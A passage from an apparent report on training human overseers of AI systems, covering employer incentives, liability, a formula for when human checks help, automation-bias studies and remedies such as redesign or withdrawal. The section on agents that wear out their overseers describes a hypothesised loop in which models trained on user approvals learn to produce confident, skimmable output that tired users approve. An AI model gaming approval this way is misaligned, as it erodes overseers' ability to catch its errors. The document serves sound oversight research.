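The course is worth having, but the company would lose money on it. Even if no staff ever left, the company would gain only €600. Patients bear the harm from mistakes, and in this example that discourages the company from training staff more than the risk of losing them does. The figures are invented, and a company with more to lose from its own mistakes would decide differently.

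### The case that employers will pay anyway

Much of the training that seems most useful is specific to one employer. Practice with the mistakes of one hospital's AI scribe, or with one company's outage procedure, is of little use to a rival that uses other software. Rivals have no reason to offer higher pay for it, so Becker's theory predicts that employers will bear much of the cost. BDA's claim that businesses train staff in their own interest is most convincing for this kind of training.

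Still, employers mainly have a self-interested reason to fund training that makes a tool productive. An employer soon notices when staff cannot use expensive software, but may never learn how many silent errors they approve. Specific training also loses its value when a worker leaves or the supplier changes the model, even if no competitor gains. And the company still receives none of the patients' €400.

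Surveys of how much training workers receive are a poor guide to their readiness for adverse conditions. In October 2024, the Pew Research Center asked American workers about job training in the previous year. About half had received some, and about a quarter of those, or roughly one worker in eight overall, said that it involved AI. The share has probably grown since, as more people use AI at work. But even a much higher share would be weak evidence of readiness, because the question did not distinguish a lesson on writing prompts from practice at catching mistakes.

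### What could change the employer's decision

**Liability** makes the employer pay for harm to others. In the ambulance example, the course becomes worthwhile for the company once it has to pay about 71% of the patients' losses. That share is hard to reach when errors go unnoticed. If only one patient in five discovered the mistake and received compensation, the company's benefit from the course would rise to about €650, still well below the cost.

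The main difficulty is a lack of evidence. In the forklift case, Ståhl and Romani point out that no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that responsibility should stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology. Otherwise, an employer could use a driver's training certificate as proof that she should have stopped the truck herself, and the training would harm the people it is meant to help.

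A new EU product liability law, which treats software as a product, makes it easier to claim against the supplier. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Because the law deals with defective products, it gives suppliers a reason to improve the system but employers little reason to train their staff.

Insurers could reward employers for training staff before anyone is hurt. An insurer might charge less if staff pass a test of whether they catch deliberately planted errors, much as insurers of private jets often require pilots to train regularly in simulators. The insurer would first need to know how much claims fall when test results improve, and new AI tools have little claims history. Insurance also covers only losses for which the employer is liable, so it can't replace the incentive to train where liability is weak.

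Subsidies suit training in general skills, because other employers benefit too. They can also help small companies and people between jobs. The Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026) announced conclusions calling for people to be able to use AI critically at all stages of life, though such conclusions do not bind governments.

A government subsidy can end up paying for training that employers would have provided anyway. Covering the ambulance company's loss would take about €660 per trainee. If four out of five employers claiming that amount would have trained their staff regardless, the government would spend about €3,300 for each additional person trained. The government could reduce this waste by paying only for practice in handling failures and a scored test, which fewer employers already provide.

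Sharing simulators reduces the cost of training. Airlines need flight simulators that cost millions, but most AI users could practise on an ordinary computer with recorded cases. The expensive part is finding the AI's errors in those cases. If a doctor takes 15 minutes to compare each AI-drafted note with the recording of the consultation, checking 300 notes takes 75 hours. Twenty hospitals using the same AI scribe could divide the work and spend less than four hours each.

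Suppliers are well placed to run such a library because they see failures at all their customers, but they may not want to publicise those failures. A professional body or regulator could collect the cases instead, if it removed patients' details. Each hospital would still have to add its own drug charts, outage procedure and errors. Of the five remedies, this one has the fewest disadvantages, but it helps only employers who already want to train.

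**Mandates** reach the others. They make the most sense where an undetected error can seriously injure someone outside the company and many workers do roughly the same job. Emergency call-taking and reading medical scans meet both conditions. For office work where errors are small and reversible, a detailed mandate would probably cost more than it saved.

A good mandate would specify what workers have to show they can do, because an hours requirement rewards attendance. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could advise employers to test overseers on recorded cases, count both kinds of mistake, and repeat the test after a major update. Small employers could draw their cases from a shared library. Regulators should first try compulsory testing of this kind in one or two occupations, because no study has yet shown that it reduces harm from AI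 errors.

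## When is training the wrong remedy?

Having a person check an AI system's output sometimes makes the result worse, although laws that require employers to train AI overseers are based on the assumption that checking improves it. In those cases, the employer may do better to change the display, add a colleague, slow the system down or stop using it than to train the person who checks.

### When a human check helps

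Let *a* be the share of an aid's outputs that are right. As before, *h* is the share of wrong outputs that a worker overrides, and *f* is the share of right outputs that she overrides. Assume that she corrects every error she catches, and that every right output she overrides becomes an error. The share of final decisions that are right is then:

accuracy with checking = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

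The first part is the right outputs she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong ones she corrects. The total is greater than *a* only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, which means:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If an AI aid is right 95% of the time, a trainee has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to raise accuracy above 95%. Amira overrides 50% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones, a ratio of 25, which raises accuracy to 95.6%. Ben overrides 70% of wrong outputs and 6.3% of right ones, a ratio of about 11, which lowers accuracy to about 92.5%. They are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but Ben's employer would get more right answers by accepting everything the aid produced.

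| Aid's accuracy | *h*/*f* must exceed | Catch rate needed if *f* is 2% | Highest *f* that perfect catching can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 6% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 18% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 38% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 49 | 98% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible | 1.0% |

A good aid is therefore hard to improve on. Even Amira would lower the accuracy of a 98% accurate aid to 97.0%. Practice at spotting errors would not be enough for Ben to improve on the 95% aid, because even if he caught all 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, he would still spoil 60 correct ones. He has to learn to leave more of the correct outputs alone.

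An employer can apply the same test without knowing *a*. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) count correct and wrong overrides separately. It follows from their definitions that checking raises accuracy only when more than half of all overrides are correct. With the 95% aid, 25 of Amira's 44 overrides per 1,000 outputs would be correct, but only 35 of Ben's 95. An expert could estimate the share of correct overrides from a sample of past ones.

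The threshold changes when one kind of mistake does more harm. If an uncaught error costs *M* and a needless override costs *F*, checking helps when:

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*) × *F*/*M*

If missing a dangerous drug combination is ten times as harmful as rejecting a sound prescription, the threshold for a 95% accurate aid falls from 19 to 1.9, and both trainees easily pass it. In 1,000 outputs, Ben catches ten more errors than Amira but wrongly rejects 41 more correct ones, so he becomes the better checker once missing an error is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a correct output. If blocking a genuine payment is twice as harmful as letting a small false one through, the threshold rises to 38, and even Amira does more harm than good.

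Checking also takes time. With the 95% aid, Amira's checking prevents a net six errors per 1,000 outputs. If each check takes a minute, her employer pays for nearly three hours of checking per error prevented.

Neither assumption behind the formula is quite true. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study sometimes recognised a defect without repairing it, so catching an error is not always enough. A needless override is not always an error, since a pharmacist who rejects a sound suggestion may choose another drug that is just as safe, or may ask a colleague and lose only a few minutes. Employers can therefore have a second person review overrides before they take effect.

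### More information can just mean more acceptance

Real checkers can fall far short of the threshold. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before but were not dealers. Each judged 16 cars with advice from the AI model GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them, which meant a checker's *h*/*f* had to exceed 3.

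One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Other groups also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, or a written explanation, or both.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overridden (*h*) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right verdicts overridden (*f*) | 32.2% | 22.6% |
| *h*/*f* | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
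| Correct decisions if they had accepted every verdict | 75% | 75% |

The extra information improved people's accuracy by about five percentage points, but mainly because they accepted more of the advice, right or wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by *d′*, was very low both with the overall verdict alone (about 0.31) and with everything (about 0.38). An employer who looked only at the rise in accuracy could easily believe that the new screen had taught people to spot errors.

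People were most easily misled when the AI's separate verdicts agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was equally likely to be right whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. When they agreed, showing them to people reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, showing them made no difference. The verdicts came from the same model, so their agreement was weak confirmation at best. But nobody told participants what a disagreement meant, and they got no feedback to learn from.

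Xu and colleagues showed lay people a model's two most likely answers. Participants adopted the model's suggestion in 77% of cases when it was right and in 61% when it was wrong.

### Cues that point to the doubtful cases

A warning about one output may help more than further detail about all of them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation.

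The ratings came from three AI models, each of which rated its confidence in the recommendation. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above, and green only if all three models reported 100% confidence. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

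All the doctors had completed at least ten hours of training in using language models, so the cues added something this training had not. This is good evidence for changing the screen as well as training its users, but not for replacing training with cues, because no untrained doctors took part. An average score also can't show whether the doctors caught more errors or made better use of good advice.

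The trial's conditions favored the cues. Half the cases contained an error, so *h* had only to exceed *f* for overriding to do more good than harm. The researchers had also planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three models made the same mistake, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that confidence scores, like training for overseers, have had inconsistent benefits. Before relying on a traffic light, a hospital should find out how often it is green on the AI system's real mistakes.

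### Changing who judges first, and who decides

Designers can also change the order of the work. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with doctors. The AI and the doctor each analysed a written case. The AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Some of the 70 American doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

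| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Doctors who gave their own analysis first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than doctors did without it. Neither did better than the AI alone, so there was no sign that the doctors' judgement improved on the AI's. The AI scored slightly higher than both groups, but the gaps could be due to chance, and its score rests on only 30 answers.

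An earlier trial with the same cases had found no significant benefit when doctors used an ordinary language model. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to their new design, since the AI working alone performed similarly in both trials. That seems plausible, but the two groups of doctors also differed in experience. About 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

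The new design also had a flaw. When the doctor went first, the AI could see her answers, and they influenced its analysis even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when she went first and 3% when the AI did. Fixing this doesn't require training doctors, because the software could withhold their answers until the AI has finished its own analysis.

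The result does not mean that hospitals could do without doctors, because somebody had already taken the patient's history, examined him and chosen the tests before the AI saw the case. A doctor at the bedside may also know something missing from the text, such as how ill the patient looks.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses mathematically what happens when people treat AI advice as new evidence although it rests on information they have already used. For example, a doctor suspects pneumonia after reading an X-ray report, then becomes almost certain because an AI system that read the same report agrees. If the person's information and the AI's overlap enough, giving the person AI advice is never the best arrangement. The person should decide alone until the AI is strong enough, and from then on the AI should decide alone.

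People can add value to a strong AI system. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team and little more than a third for people alone. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses, so people contributed mostly by choosing well between them. But Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone.

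Adding a second person can work better than giving the first one advice from an AI system. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Across their ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The AI was right 77% of the time. The second person tended to confirm its right answers, whereas people who had already given a different answer rarely changed it after seeing the AI's advice.

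A similar arrangement could make Ben's suspicion useful. Suppose a colleague independently reviews the 95 outputs in 1,000 that he wants to override. If she upholds four fifths of his 35 correct objections and one fifth of his 60 mistaken ones, the pair correct 28 errors and introduce 12. Accuracy rises to 96.6%, better than Amira achieves alone, and the colleague reviews fewer than a tenth of the cases. But she needs enough time to review them properly, which the busy co-pilots in Skitka's experiment did not have.

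### Agents that wear out their overseers

A person who oversees an AI agent may have to judge dozens of steps instead of one answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that developers build agents in ways that defeat the oversight they ask users to provide. The user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, checking its results and thinking about what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records faster than she can read them. Overseeing it also makes her a worse overseer, because it asks for permission so often that she begins to approve without looking, and because her own skills fade, as Bainbridge warned.

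They also describe how this could get worse with each new version. Suppose a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains the next model to get more of them. Tired users are more likely to approve a confident summary or a plan that is easy to skim, so the model would learn to produce more of these, and the next user would have even less reason to look closely.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and some parts are better supported than others. The account of tired approval fits the shortcuts that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues. The claim about skill loss has weaker support, because the colonoscopy studies give little evidence that experts permanently lose a skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe the training loop as potential and do not show it happening in a product.

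The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It answers that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts, often over many steps. That difference is real, but people do adapt to some failures, as the Berlin students did to missed alarms.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. But they point out that a tired person won't read a good explanation carefully, and that no screen design can offset the effects of hours spent approving actions. They therefore want employers to provide breaks, rotate people between tasks and stop rewarding them for volume. They ask developers to limit what the agent can do without permission, group related actions into one review, and have users record their own view before seeing the agent's. *The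 Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) also makes separate recommendations for agent developers and deployers.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi think training overseers can be useful even before developers build better agents. Their remedies include regular work without AI and training in how to judge its output, and they say that neither design nor the employer's measures will be enough alone.

A calculation shows why the two can strengthen each other. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers must have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act on it. Suppose the information is available for only half of an agent's errors, and a worker succeeds at each of the other three steps 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, she stops 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 26%, of the errors.

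| Change | Errors stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Training raises correct interpretation from 80% to 95% | 30% |
| Redesign makes the information available for 90% of errors | 46% |
| Both | 55% |

Training adds about five percentage points with the old design and nearly nine with the new one, because the new design gives the worker more evidence to interpret. These figures are invented, and in another workplace training might help more than the redesign. But if one step almost always fails, improving the others will achieve very little.

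### How to choose a remedy

An employer can find the weak step with a small experiment. It gives some of its best workers recorded cases with known errors, all the evidence they want and plenty of time. It then repeats the test with new cases, first without the extra time and then without the extra evidence as well. If these workers miss most errors even under the best conditions, training the rest of the staff is unlikely to help. If they start to miss errors only when the extra evidence is gone, the problem is that the screen doesn't show enough evidence.

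| What the employer finds | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Skilled workers catch the errors under normal conditions, but others don't | Training |
| Workers catch the errors only when somebody puts the evidence in front of them | Redesign |
| Workers catch the errors when they have time, but the queue is too long | More staff |
| The system acts before anyone could reasonably step in | Slower operation |
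| Nobody can catch the errors reliably, and they do serious harm | Withdrawal, at least for those cases |
| Errors do little harm, and workers' overrides are mostly wrong | No routine check, only a regular sample |

Training suits workers who have the evidence, time and authority to act but lack the skill. The employer should still find out what they get wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss caused by following an aid too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell situations apart. A worker who overrides the aid too often may need only a rule, such as having to name a fact that contradicts its answer before rejecting it. One who can't tell right answers from wrong ones needs to know the job better, which takes longer.

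**Redesign** should come first when a fault in the system affects everyone who uses it. One software change can help all current and future workers, whereas training has to reach each worker and may fade. If a tool that summarises contracts often leaves out termination clauses, the supplier could make it display the original clause beside each summary. The employer should measure *h* and *f* before and after the change, since the used-car experiment shows that a more informative screen can raise accuracy while making people catch fewer errors. An employer that buys its software may have to change supplier to get a better design, and can train people in the meantime.

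**More staff** help when work arrives faster than people can check it. An agent that proposes 90 actions an hour, each needing a two-minute review, would keep three people busy every minute. In practice three would not be enough, because the actions won't arrive evenly. In a simple queueing model with one reviewer, the average wait is as long as an average review when the reviewer is busy half the time, and nine times as long when she is busy 90% of the time. The people who handled requests from Waymo's taxis during the San Francisco power cut faced this kind of backlog. Extra staff also need clear duties. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applied its framework to hiring and found a risk that each of two overseers would leave the job to the other.

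**Slower operation** makes sense when waiting does less harm than a mistake. A payment agent could hold transfers to new accounts for an hour, or ask for approval only above a certain amount, so that reviewers saw ten cases an hour instead of 90. This won't work for a collision warning, which is useless if it comes late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that people may be unable to monitor agents that work at superhuman speed, and that an emergency stop or an undo function may fail when actions are irreversible. It adds that effective oversight can cost so much that an autonomous agent loses its main advantage. An employer should include that cost when deciding whether to buy the agent, so that it doesn't drop the checks later because of an expense it hadn't expected.

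**Withdrawal** is the right choice when the best affordable combination of people and AI does more harm than people working without AI. This depends on how harmful the errors are as well as how many there are. Suppose that call-takers make 60 errors in 1,000 calls unaided, and would make 44 with a triage aid that is right 95% of the time and checking as good as Amira's. If 25 of those 44 are uncaught wrong addresses, each three times as harmful as an ordinary error, the total harm is 25 × 3 + 19 = 94, compared with 60 without the aid. Keeping the aid and telling staff to be more careful would leave patients worse off.

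The employer can withdraw part of the system instead of all of it. If most of the harm comes from the addresses the aid enters, the centre could turn off that function, have call-takers enter addresses themselves and keep the aid's suggestions about priority. It could turn the function back on when tests on recorded calls show that a new version, with call-takers checking it, leads to less harm than call-takers working alone.
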